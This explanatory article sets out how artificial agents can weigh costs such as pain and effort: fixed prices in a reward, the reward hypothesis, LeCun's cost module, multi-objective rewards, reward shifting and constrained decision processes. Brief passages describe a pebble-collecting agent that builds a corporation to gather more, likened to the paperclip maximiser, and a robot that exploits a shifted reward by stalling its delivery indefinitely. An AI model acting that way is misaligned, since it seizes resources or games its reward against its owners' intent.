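# How artificial agents should represent costs such as pain and effort when pursuing goals

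## What it means for an agent to have a cost

An artificial agent is a program or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Pursuing a goal usually has costs. A delivery robot drains its battery, wears down its joints and may overheat its electronics, and a program that plans the robot's route uses computation. The agent's designer has to decide how such costs affect its choices. Each unit of strain might count for the same amount against every goal, some costs might rule out an action however valuable the goal is, or the amount a cost counts for might change with the circumstances.

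Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of pain, the most familiar signal that steers a body away from harm. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or potential tissue damage. It distinguishes pain from nociception, the mere detection of actual or threatened damage, and adds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Roboticists mostly need only the narrower notion. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, attribute artificial nociception, not subjective pain, to their skin-covered robot arm. In this functional sense, "pain" in a machine is an aversive signal, meaning one that steers the agent away from whatever produces it. The design problem arises whether or not anything feels the signal.

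### States, rewards and returns

The mathematics comes largely from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state, which for a robot might include its position, battery charge and casing temperature. The agent picks an action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the previous state and the action, and receives a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward function as assigning a single number to each such transition, and uses a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, to represent the value of time.

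A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Because the agent maximises the return rather than the next reward, it can accept a bad step to reach a good one. A reward of −4 followed by a reward of +10 gives a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, which is better than the 0 it would get by standing still.

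The reward is one number, with no separate compartment for costs. A designer who wants heat to matter can subtract it from the same number that records the delivery:

reward = goal value − (pain price × pain) − (effort price × effort)

Two weights convert units of pain and effort into units of goal value, which puts all three on a single scale. The designer usually subtracts the weighted pain and effort from the goal value, but can instead leave heat out of the reward and forbid the agent to exceed a certain temperature, or wire the heat sensor directly to the motors.

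### Damage, signal, price and use

"The cost of pain" can mean any of four things. The damage is a change in the body, such as a worn bearing or a burn. The signal is a sensor's or nerve's reading of that damage. The weight is how much goal value the agent will give up to avoid one unit of the signal. The use is how the signal affects control, such as by changing what the agent learns, influencing a current choice or interrupting an action under way.

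*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) collects several medical cases in which damage, the signal of damage, and the unpleasantness of that signal do not all occur together. Brain tissue has no damage receptors, so a stroke can destroy a large region of cortex without pain. Children born without nociception injure themselves badly without feeling pain. In both cases there is damage but no signal. An amputee can feel severe pain in a limb that no longer exists, which is a signal without damage at the place where the pain seems to be. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury, sense pain but do not find it unpleasant. In engineering terms, it is natural to interpret asymbolia as a signal that no longer carries any cost, though philosophers dispute this interpretation.

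Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, builds the same separations into one simulated agent. The agent has a body whose integrity M falls a little in every period:

M(next) = M(now) − wear of the work done ÷ κ

Here κ is the body's resistance to wear. It differs between bodies, and the agent observes neither κ nor M. The agent instead receives a felt signal s, which rises with the load and with existing wear, and also varies with noise and individual sensitivity. Identical work can therefore produce different signals in two bodies, and bodies with the same signal can wear at different rates. The overall score is total yield minus w times total felt signal, where w is a weight. A ceiling τ also limits the felt load that the agent may plan for. The main experiments use the ceiling to guide the agent's choices because Maass can derive τ from published measurements of the stress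 at which tissue begins to fail, whereas someone would have to choose w.

Maass can remove the separate parts one at a time. In one simulation, each machine in a fleet cannot tolerate one of eight classes of work, and nobody knows in advance which one. A machine is written off after its third incident. Agents that learned with every part in place lost 15 per cent of their machines, while those without the pain signal lost 55 per cent. Setting the penalty on pain to zero made no detectable difference, with 9 per cent lost and the same overall score. Maass's explanation is that damage already reduced the fleet's earnings, since a machine that is written off stops earning. A penalty on pain is therefore often a stand-in for later losses. It may be redundant if those losses affect the reward anyway and the agent looks far enough ahead to count them. It is more useful when the losses come too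 late for the agent to count, or fall on somebody else.

Robot skins show the difference between a pain signal and actual damage. The arm that Babayeva and colleagues built converts a change in pressure on a skin pad into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is zero below 6 hectopascals, then rises to 0.35 at 12 and 1 at 20. The team set these thresholds by trial on their own robot. The system does not check whether the arm has been harmed, so the designers assume the link between gain and damage. An electronic skin from City University of Hong Kong (2025) has separate functions for pain and injury. Its pain detection triggers a protective response to intense or persistent pressure without central processing, and its injury sensing locates damaged areas so that someone can replace them.

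### Interrupting, learning, choosing

These skins use the signal to interrupt the task. When the pressure passes the threshold, Babayeva and colleagues' arm stops its task, withdraws, returns to where it was before the contact and resumes. The controller does not take the task's value into account.

Engineers might want a robot to react to contact without waiting for its learned policy. In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a humanoid robot whose policy updates 50 times a second, so a touch can wait up to 20 milliseconds for the next update. Their reflex bypasses the policy and reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds, before the first peak of the impact. Compared with an identical reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds, it lowered the first force peak by 34.1 per cent and cut the impulse of the contact (force added up over time) from 0.2632 to 0.1225 newton-seconds.

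Besides being fast, the reflex had to be protected from the policy. Training had taught the policy to correct any departure from its planned motion, so it could weaken or cancel a sudden withdrawal. Wang and colleagues hide the reflex from the policy by subtracting the reflex movement from the joint positions the policy observes and adding it back to the motor commands. During training, they also penalise the policy whenever its output drifts from what it would have been without the reflex. The calculation of the withdrawal weighs several factors against each other, including too short a retreat, the inertia of the body parts that must move and sideways shifts in the centre of mass. It does not include the value of the task, so the reflex interrupts the task without being weighed against it.

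A reflex alone does not stop the robot from planning the same collision tomorrow. Preventing that takes learning, which Seymour, in *Pain*, regards as the main reason that animals have pain. A child who touches a hot stove limits the burn by pulling the hand away, but most of the benefit comes from leaving stoves alone afterwards. In Seymour's reinforcement-learning account, pain is the internal signal that trains the brain's estimates of value, and it is distinct from the nociceptive sensing that feeds it. The quick defensive responses form a separate, lower layer, and through Pavlovian learning, cues that predict harm can come to trigger them before the harm occurs.

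Maass measured the effect of memory in a simulation of 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out. Workers who had no strain signal and worked at full effort every day ended their careers at an average age of 55.2. Those who felt the strain but remembered nothing past the day lasted until 56.2, and those who also remembered which tasks had hurt lasted until 59.6. The workers without memory returned to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career. However, a simulated care robot that could compute the strain of every task from its motor signals did slightly worse with a memory than without one, since memory gave it no new information.

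The remaining use of the signal, tipping a choice between actions before the agent commits to one, is where prices, limits and priorities compete.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver. It can take a hot corridor, with a pain of 4 and an effort of 2, or a longer, cool corridor, with a pain of 0 and an effort of 5. It can also wait, which involves no pain or effort but leaves the parcel undelivered. Let V be the value of the delivery, and assume there is no discounting.

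When pain and effort both have a weight of 1, the hot corridor costs 4 for pain plus 2 for effort, or 6, and the cool one costs 5, all for effort. The robot takes the cool corridor if the parcel's value V is more than 5 and otherwise waits. Halving the weight on pain lowers the cost of the hot corridor to 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 and leaves the cool one at 5, so the robot takes the hot corridor for any parcel worth more than 4. If the weight on effort stays at 1, the two corridors cost the same when the weight on pain is 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 + 2 = 5. Below that weight, the hot corridor costs less.

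The example also shows why the signal and its price need separate names. If the price stays at 1 but a faulty heat sensor reads 2 instead of 4, the total cost of the hot corridor is again 4, and the robot behaves just as it did when the price was low. An observer who saw only its choices could not tell which fault it had. The two faults lead to different behavior if the robot may not enter any corridor with a pain reading above 3. The robot with the faulty sensor can then enter the hot corridor, but the robot with the low price cannot, because its reading is still 4.

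If the cool corridor is closed, the robot must either go through the heat or not deliver the parcel. With a fixed weight of 1 on pain, it goes through if the parcel is worth more than 6. With a pain limit of 3, it waits, however much the parcel is worth. If costs only break ties between actions that serve the goal equally well, it goes through however much that hurts, because no other action delivers the parcel.

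| Rule | Both open, V = 3 | Both open, V = 10 | Cool closed, V = 10 | Cool closed, V = 10, pain raised to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain price fixed at 1 | waits | cool | hot | waits |
| Pain price fixed at 0.5 | waits | hot | hot | waits |
| Pain limit of 3 | waits | cool | waits | waits |
| Costs only break ties | cool | cool | hot | hot |

Effort has a weight of 1 in the first three rows. The last row breaks ties by total cost, with pain and effort each given a weight of 1. When both corridors are open and the parcel is worth 10, a pain weight of 1, a pain limit of 3 and the tie-breaking rule all send the robot down the cool corridor. A test that gives the robot an easy way to avoid the pain therefore will not show which of the three it uses.

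### Two readings of "lowest-cost penalty"

The last row matters because, in ordinary speech, treating pain as a "lowest-cost penalty" can mean either of two designs. In the first, the least-cost choice, pain has a constant cost and the agent takes the lowest-cost route to its goal. In the second, a strict priority with the goal on top, pain ranks last among the agent's concerns, so it counts only when the options are tied on all the others.

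The designs agree whenever several routes lead to the same result, which may be why people confuse them. They differ when every route is painful. An agent that gives pain a constant weight eventually gives up, as the final column shows at a pain of 40, while an agent that ranks pain last never does. Making the weight very small brings the first agent's behavior closer to the second's, but it still gives up at some point. With a weight of 0.01 on pain and 1 on effort, the robot will carry a parcel worth 10 through a pain of 700 but not through a pain of 900. Depending on how an engineer interprets a request for a "lowest-cost penalty", the result can therefore be a cautious robot or one that accepts any amount of pain to deliver a parcel of little value.

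### What a fixed price leaves open

An agent that gives pain a fixed weight can still accept more of it for a more important goal. With the cool corridor closed and both weights at 1, the robot declines the heat for a parcel worth 5 but accepts it for a parcel worth 7. The cost is the same in both cases, but only the second parcel is valuable enough to justify it. So the claim that important goals should justify more pain is no objection to a fixed weight.

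The main disagreement is about the choice between routes. When both corridors are open, the robot compares V − 6 for the hot corridor with V − 5 for the cool one, so V cancels. The robot therefore still takes the cool corridor if the parcel's value rises from 10 to 1,000. If it switched to the hot corridor as the stakes rose, the weight it gives pain relative to effort must have fallen from 1 to below 0.75.

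That test needs care, because other changes can look like a change in the weight the agent gives pain. If the hot corridor is quicker and the parcel is urgent, the delivery is worth more by that route, and the difference belongs in the goal value. If the robot's casing is already scorched, the same heat may do more harm, and a good pain signal would be stronger, as it is in Maass's agent when the body wears. A case for changing the weight needs a difference that remains after the goal and the signal have been measured properly.

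One of the three main positions is that a unit of pain or effort should always offset the same amount of goal value, whatever the goal, the situation or the agent's history. The second is that some costs should act as limits or commands that no goal can override, however valuable. The third is that the weight given to a cost should change with uncertainty, bodily state or the goal at stake. Seymour takes a similar view of the brain, arguing that pain works best as a control signal when it varies with how much there is still to learn and how much the animal's actions can change what happens next.

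## The case for a fixed price

The simplest way to make an agent account for costs is to multiply each cost by a fixed price, subtract the results from the value of the goal, and have the agent maximize the expected total. This design produces much of the behavior that people want from more complicated ones, including a readiness to accept more pain for a more valuable goal. It also handles risk, since a one-in-four chance of a pain of 4 counts the same as a certain pain of 1. Standard learning methods can use the result directly because they work with one number per step, and an engineer who dislikes the robot's behavior has only two prices to check, one for pain and one for effort.

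Another argument is that an agent whose goals meet a short list of consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising a single sum, even if nobody designed it to.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made the question precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by treating a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between them. They prove that a reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

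Four of the axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two gambles, or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as a ranking, but having no view does not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order. A robot that prefers the cool corridor to the hot one also prefers a coin flip between the cool corridor and waiting to the same flip between the hot corridor and waiting.
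- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The continuity axiom gives every cost a finite price. Suppose delivering unhurt is worth 10, waiting is worth 0, and being burned without delivering is worth −40. A gamble with an 80% chance of delivering unhurt and a 20% chance of being burned without delivering is then as good as waiting, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. Bowling and colleagues show that a hard limit on a cost can violate both continuity and independence, so such limits need a separate justification.

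The first four axioms assign a utility to every complete history. A designer could use the change in utility at each step as the agent's reward. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened before, and the agent would then need a perfect memory to compute it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Suppose there is no discounting, a coin flip will decide which of two futures the robot gets, and the robot must suffer a burn before one of them. The axiom requires the robot to be indifferent about which future the burn comes before.

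With all five axioms in place, the utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step.

The fifth axiom constrains how an agent can weigh pain. Suppose a burn is worth −4, a delivery 10 and an idle day 0. If the burn comes before the delivery, the coin flip has an average value of (6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3. If it comes before the idle day, the average is (−4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two arrangements. An agent that counts the same burn as only −2 when a delivery follows would value the first arrangement at (8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4 and the second still at 3, so it would not be indifferent. Its values would fit the equation only if γ were 1.2, which is above the permitted maximum. The theorem also makes the reward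 unique up to a positive scale factor, so a designer can double every reward without changing the agent's goal, but doubling only the penalty for pain changes it.

However, r(t) can be any function of what the agent currently observes and does. It may subtract 2 for a burn when the parcel is labelled "urgent" and 4 when it is not, provided the robot can see the label. The axioms therefore support a single stable reward function, but not the stronger conclusion that pain should carry the same penalty in every situation.

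They also exclude some goals from the start. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or that have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable. Completeness is easy to accept for a battery and a motor that the owner can replace at a known cost, but much less obvious when the damage falls on a bystander.

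### Trading round a cycle

The traditional defence of such axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose something and get nothing in return. In the earlier example, the hot corridor has a pain of 4 and an effort of 2, and the cool one has an effort of 5. Suppose the robot will make its delivery one evening later in the week and has currently booked the hot corridor. It has 10 points of goal value to spend, and a dispatcher charges 0.75 points to change a booking. The parcel, the corridors and the damage done by the heat stay the same throughout. Only the robot's pain price changes, from 1 in the morning to 0.5 in the afternoon.

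| Time | Pain price | Cost of hot | Cost of cool | Change of booking | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First morning | 1 | 6 | 5 | hot to cool | 9.25 |
| First afternoon | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | cool to hot | 8.5 |
| Second morning | 1 | 6 | 5 | hot to cool | 7.75 |
| Second afternoon | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | cool to hot | 7 |

Each change requires 0.75 points and saves the robot 1 point, judged by its pain price at the time. After two days the robot has the booking it started with and 3 fewer points. This can't happen with a constant price, because the robot gives up points to leave the hot corridor only if its pain price is above about 0.94, and to return only if the price is below about 0.56.

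A robot can lose in the same way without a dispatcher to trade with. If its price drifts while it is walking, it may set off towards the cool corridor, turn back, and then turn round again, using up battery each time.

The argument does not apply to every agent whose price changes. A robot that could foresee its own drift would know that its price would be low by the evening of the delivery, so it would refuse the first change of booking. The cycle also does not affect an agent whose price depends on when the pain occurs rather than on when the agent makes the decision.

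### Writing the situation into the state

A defender of changing weights can use that distinction to reply. Suppose the heat really does twice as much harm in the morning, perhaps because the casing is brittle after a cold night. Morning and evening trips through the hot corridor are then different outcomes, and one reward function can subtract 1 per unit of pain for the first and 0.5 for the second. A robot due to travel in the evening uses the evening figure whenever it plans, so it never pays for changing its booking back and forth. Because the designer has included the time of day in the state, the agent is consistent even though the weight on pain varies.

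The same move answers several technical objections to reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proved that rewards depending only on the current state and action, called Markov rewards, cannot express some tasks. In one example, the designer wants the agent to take different actions in two places but does not care which action it takes in which place. A robot might have to go out by one corridor and return by the other, in either order. The right action in one place then depends on the choice in the other, which the current state does not show. Bowling and colleagues report that later work solved the problem by adding the missing information to the state.

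They treat risk in a similar way. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. A designer who dislikes variance enough wants it to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do that only if its state records the first number.

It is debatable how much this helps the case for a fixed price. If the state can include anything, almost any pattern of changing weights counts as a fixed function of a bigger state, so the claim that the reward is fixed rules out very little. A defender can strengthen the claim by proposing that the price stays constant while the brittle casing produces a stronger signal in the morning. That version makes a definite prediction, but it needs a sensor that can detect the difference. Another drawback of bigger states is that the agent has more situations to learn about.

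### LeCun's hard-wired discomfort

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a well-known design that seems to use a fixed price. A world model predicts the results of actions the agent has not yet taken, and a cost module turns each predicted state into a single number for the agent's "discomfort". To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the resulting states and adds up the discomfort. It revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and plans again.

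The discomfort C in a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost. For a robot, LeCun's terms include excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, heavy power consumption and a low battery. TC is a trainable critic, which has its own weighted terms and learns from stored experience to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that neither learning nor outside modification can make the agent drift towards bad behavior.

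LeCun's design fixes which conditions produce discomfort and how strongly each one registers, but the weight given to that discomfort can change. The fixed part is the intrinsic cost, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) calls "hard-wired and immutable". Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, likewise describe it as hard-wired and not trainable. These short descriptions make the design look like a fixed price, but LeCun's 2022 paper gives control of the weights u₁, u₂ and so on to the configurator, a module that prepares the rest of the system for the task at hand. If the configurator halves the weight on heat for an urgent parcel, the robot takes the hot corridor, and the equations set no minimum for the weight. Meta AI lists how to build and train the configurator among the open questions, so the part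 of the design that would decide how much pain counts is also one of the least developed.

The configurator need not expose the agent to the trading cycle. If it sets the weights at the start of each task and keeps them fixed until the end, the robot compares all its routes using the same weights. The robot can become exposed to the cycle if the configurator changes the weights mid-task for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

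LeCun's later version, presented in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), separates the goal from the protection. It combines a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, with "guardrail" objectives, which he describes as immutable terms that ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every state along the predicted path, so a plan that ends well is still penalised for any dangerous state on the way. They also apply at every level when the agent divides a long plan into smaller ones. But the planner still minimises the combined objectives, so a goal can outweigh a guardrail unless the guardrail's penalty rises without bound. If entering the hot corridor adds a penalty of 50, for example, the robot will go in to deliver a parcel worth 60.

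LeCun has kept the general approach since. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes specifying a target state and searching for the actions that lead to it. *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (Observer, 2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is building world models that choose actions by their predicted results.

### Getting the price wrong

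A common complaint about fixed prices is that a high one stops the agent from acting and a low one lets it wear itself out. Suppose the cool corridor is closed, and each trip through the hot one uses up a fiftieth of a motor that costs 100 to replace, so the damage per trip is worth 2. Each trip causes 4 units of pain, so the correct price is 0.5 per unit. Adding 2 for effort brings the real cost of a trip to 4. At a price of 3 per unit, the robot calculates a cost of 14 and turns down a parcel worth 10, which would have left it 6 ahead. At a price of 0.1, it calculates a cost of 2.4 and accepts parcels worth 3. Fifty of those parcels bring in 150 but use 100 in effort and destroy a motor worth 100, for a net loss of 50.

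Both robots have the wrong price, but a changing price could also be wrong, so the complaint is about calibration, which is hard. If bodies differ in their resistance to wear, as in Maass's simulations, one price for a whole fleet would be too high for the sturdy robots and too low for the fragile ones. The designer could fit a price to each robot and then hold it constant, but only after seeing how quickly that robot wears.

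A high price also causes a problem during learning. A legged robot falls many times before it can walk anywhere useful. If every fall brings a large penalty, the robot may learn that standing still gets the most reward and never find out how much reward walking would bring.

Designers of software agents meet the same problem of scale when they add a secondary term to a reward. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for agents that search for information. It is the score for the final answer plus 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right material, with both the score and the measure ranging from 0 to 1. Progress can add at most 0.25, so it decides only between answers with similar scores. To choose the coefficient, the researchers applied several candidates to 3,840 saved attempts from short training runs and checked how often each one reversed the order of two attempts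 at the same question.

If a pain reading cannot exceed 1 and its price is 0.25, pain alone will never make the agent abandon a goal worth more than 0.25. Capping the signal is therefore a simple way to keep pain from freezing the agent. However, the cap does not discourage wear once the reading reaches 1, because further damage adds no cost. Designers face the same problem of choosing a coefficient when they penalize energy use or the length of a model's reasoning.

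Another objection is that a sum lets later gains cancel an early injury. If an injury on a robot's first step counts as −20 and every later step earns 3, with a discount factor of 0.9, the later earnings are worth 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 27, so the total is 7 and the robot accepts the injury. A defender can answer that this choice is correct if the figures are. Injuries usually reduce what a body can do afterwards, and if this one cuts later earnings to 2 per step, they are worth only 18 and the robot refuses. This answer works when the same party bears the injury and collects the gains, but it is much weaker if the robot burns a passer-by and its owner receives the 27.

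### One number or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied with the broadest attack on a single reward, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that an agent with several conflicting concerns should receive a separate reward for each.

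One mathematical objection to fixed weights is that they can never select certain compromises. For example, a robot might have three routes: one with a pain of 10 and no effort, one with no pain and an effort of 10, and one with 6 of each. With a weight of a on pain and b on effort, the weighted totals are 10a, 10b and 6a + 6b. The first two average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them is always lower than the third. A robot that picks the lowest total will therefore never take the third route, whatever positive weights it uses, even if its owner dislikes extremes and would choose that one.

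A single number can still work if it is not a weighted sum. Squaring the totals before adding them gives costs of 100, 100 and 72, so the middle route is best. But each unit of pain now costs more than the last. The first costs 1, and the sixth costs 36 − 25 = 11. Because the robot receives its reward step by step, its state must record how much pain it has already had. The robot can therefore keep a single reward, but not a constant price for pain. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a strict priority, a problem that the next position takes up.

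Their practical argument is that an agent that observes only the total cannot tell what it consists of. If the robot has learned only that the hot corridor costs 6, it must relearn the cost when its owner changes the price of pain. If it has recorded a pain of 4 and an effort of 2, it can calculate the new cost immediately. Separate records also let an engineer see which trade-off led to an accident. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that records the two separately can detect that it has no settled trade-off between them and refer the decision to a person.

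The robot can record and predict pain and effort separately and still use a fixed price, by applying constant weights to them only when it chooses an action. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that an agent with several rewards needs some way to decide between actions.

Bowling and colleagues address the dispute with the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They grant that several rewards can express more goals than one can, but point out that these extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. The disagreement is then about whether an agent's goals ought to satisfy the axioms. Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and the brain's "exchange rate" between drives seems to vary with context. Whether brains use a common currency at all is an empirical question, but hunger alone does not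 rule out a single reward, because a reward function can take the state of the body as an input.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a safety argument. They point to an agent imagined by Silver and colleagues, which receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects and might eventually develop new technologies or build a corporation to collect more. They compare it to the well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. But the pebble collector is dangerous because its reward leaves out everything except pebbles. A list of several rewards would have the same fault if its designer forgot to include the harm the agent could do.

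### Where zero lies

Prices settle how far apart two outcomes are, but they do not settle which outcomes count as punishments. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. The return becomes

(r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c = 5 to every reward, with a discount factor γ = 0.9, raises the value of every policy by exactly 50 from every starting state, so the best policy remains the best. A patrol robot that receives −4 in a hot room and −1 in a cool one will make the same choices if it receives 1 and 4 instead. Both penalties have become rewards, but the difference between the rooms, which the price of pain determines, is still 3.

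Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change which behaviour is best if the agent can end the episode. Over T steps the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T, so a positive constant favours long episodes. Suppose a robot loses 1 on each step and gets a bonus of 4 for a delivery that takes five steps, with no discounting. Delivering gives −5 + 4 = −1 and switching itself off at the start gives 0, so it switches off. Adding 1 to every step makes delivering worth 4, so it delivers. If we add 2 instead, every step earns 1. Delivering promptly is then worth 9, but wandering for ten steps first is worth 19, so the robot has a reason to put off the delivery indefinitely.

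The behavior changes because switching off still counts as 0. If the designer treats "off" as a state that lasts forever, adds the constant there too, and discounts future rewards, the original ranking returns. Likewise, under Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the designer can rescale a reward but not shift it, because the goals in the theorem rank histories of different lengths and a constant adds more to the longer ones.

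In an endless task, the choice between −4 and 1 makes no difference to a machine that feels nothing, but it could matter to one that feels the signals. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that sentience comes in degrees and that reinforcement learning resembles a simplified form of some welfare-relevant processes in animal brains. He concludes that even present-day agents deserve very small but nonzero moral consideration, and that the issue may become more important as industry uses more of them. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems might have experiences such as pain and pleasure, and looks for ways to improve those experiences while also considering performance. On either view, a designer who could replace punishments with smaller rewards without worsening behavior would have a reason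 to consider it.

Whether the replacement would help depends on which quantity is felt. If it is the reward itself, turning −4 into 1 might turn something unpleasant into something mildly pleasant. Thomas considers a different candidate, the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse things go than the agent predicted:

error = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here V is the agent's estimate of the return from a state. Dopamine appears to play a role similar to the error's in parts of the brain, so Thomas suggests that positive errors might resemble what humans experience when dopamine rises. But once the agent has learned the shifted rewards, the constant cancels out of the error, because c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0. Similarly, if a robot compares its current reward with its historical average, as in Tomasik's example, the constant eventually raises the average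 too.

The shift can still affect the errors during learning. If the patrol robot's estimates all start at 0, its first visit to the hot room produces an error of −4 under the original rewards and +1 under the shifted ones. Starting the estimates at 50 under the shifted rewards removes this difference.

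## The case for limits and strict priorities

If an agent gives pain a fixed weight, a valuable enough goal can outweigh any amount of it. That is hard to defend when the agent would burn a passer-by, or when damage rises sharply at a known threshold, such as the temperature at which a battery catches fire.

The second position keeps such costs separate from the goal instead of combining them in one total. The designer sets a maximum cost, and the agent pursues its goal as well as it can within that limit. A stricter variant ranks safety above the goal, so the agent uses the goal only to choose between equally safe options. Some philosophers think pain itself works this way, as a command with a priority.

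### The price inside a limit

The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. Its problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ

where π is a policy, R(π) is its expected return, C(π) is its expected cost and τ is the ceiling.

A standard way to solve this turns the ceiling back into a price. Suppose the agent pays λ for each unit of cost above the ceiling and gets λ back for each unit below it. Its score, known as the Lagrangian, is then

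L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − τ)

Suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 after seeing the policy. If the policy breaks the ceiling, the opponent can lower the score without limit by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves a score of R(π). The policy with the best worst-case score therefore solves the original problem.

Solvers work in the opposite order. They fix λ, find the policy with the best score for it, and then look for the λ at which that best score is lowest. With λ fixed, λτ is a constant, so the agent maximises R − λC, just like an agent with a fixed weight on cost. But here the ceiling, the environment and the available goals determine λ, which is called the multiplier, so nobody chooses it.

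Suppose only the hot corridor is open, each trip has a pain of 4 and an effort of 2, and the robot may average a pain of 10 a day, which allows two and a half trips. With parcels worth 10, 9 and 5 each day, it delivers the first two every day and the third every other day. One more unit of permitted pain would allow another quarter of a trip with the third parcel, which is worth 3 after subtracting effort, so the multiplier is 0.75. If the third parcel is worth 9, the multiplier is 1.75. If there are only two parcels, the robot never reaches the limit and the multiplier is 0. A constant limit therefore implies a weight on pain that changes with the number and value of the parcels.

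### A limit that no price can reproduce

It might seem that a designer could work out the multiplier once, install it as a fixed price and forget about the ceiling. A small example shows why this can fail. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, action B has a reward and a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 5. If the agent takes A with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both 10p. The ceiling requires p to be at most 0.5, so the best policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. At a price of λ, the score is

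10p − λ(10p − 5) = 10p(1 − λ) + 5λ

At any price below 1, the score rises with p, so the agent always picks A, at an average cost of 10. At any price above 1, it always picks B and earns nothing. At exactly 1, p drops out and every policy scores 5, including always picking A. A price of 1 therefore gives the right value, since 5 is the most the agent can earn under the ceiling, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer flipping the coin to any other policy.

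*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. In its example, a patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If both regions have a weight below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region has the higher weight and that weight is above 1, the agent stays there permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. This happens because an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained one often does not. When the best constrained policy has to randomise, some policy that doesn't will score equally well at the right weight, so the weight cannot make the agent prefer the best one.

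Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent works. After each period the agent updates it:

λ(next) = λ(now) + η × (cost − τ), but never below 0

Here η is a small step size. In the A/B example, suppose η = 0.08, λ starts at 0 and the agent acts once per period. The agent picks A three times, which raises λ to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2. It then picks B, which lowers λ to 0.8, and from there it alternates between A and B. The average cost approaches 5 without a coin flip. The multiplier is η times the accumulated overspend, so it records how far the agent has exceeded its allowance.

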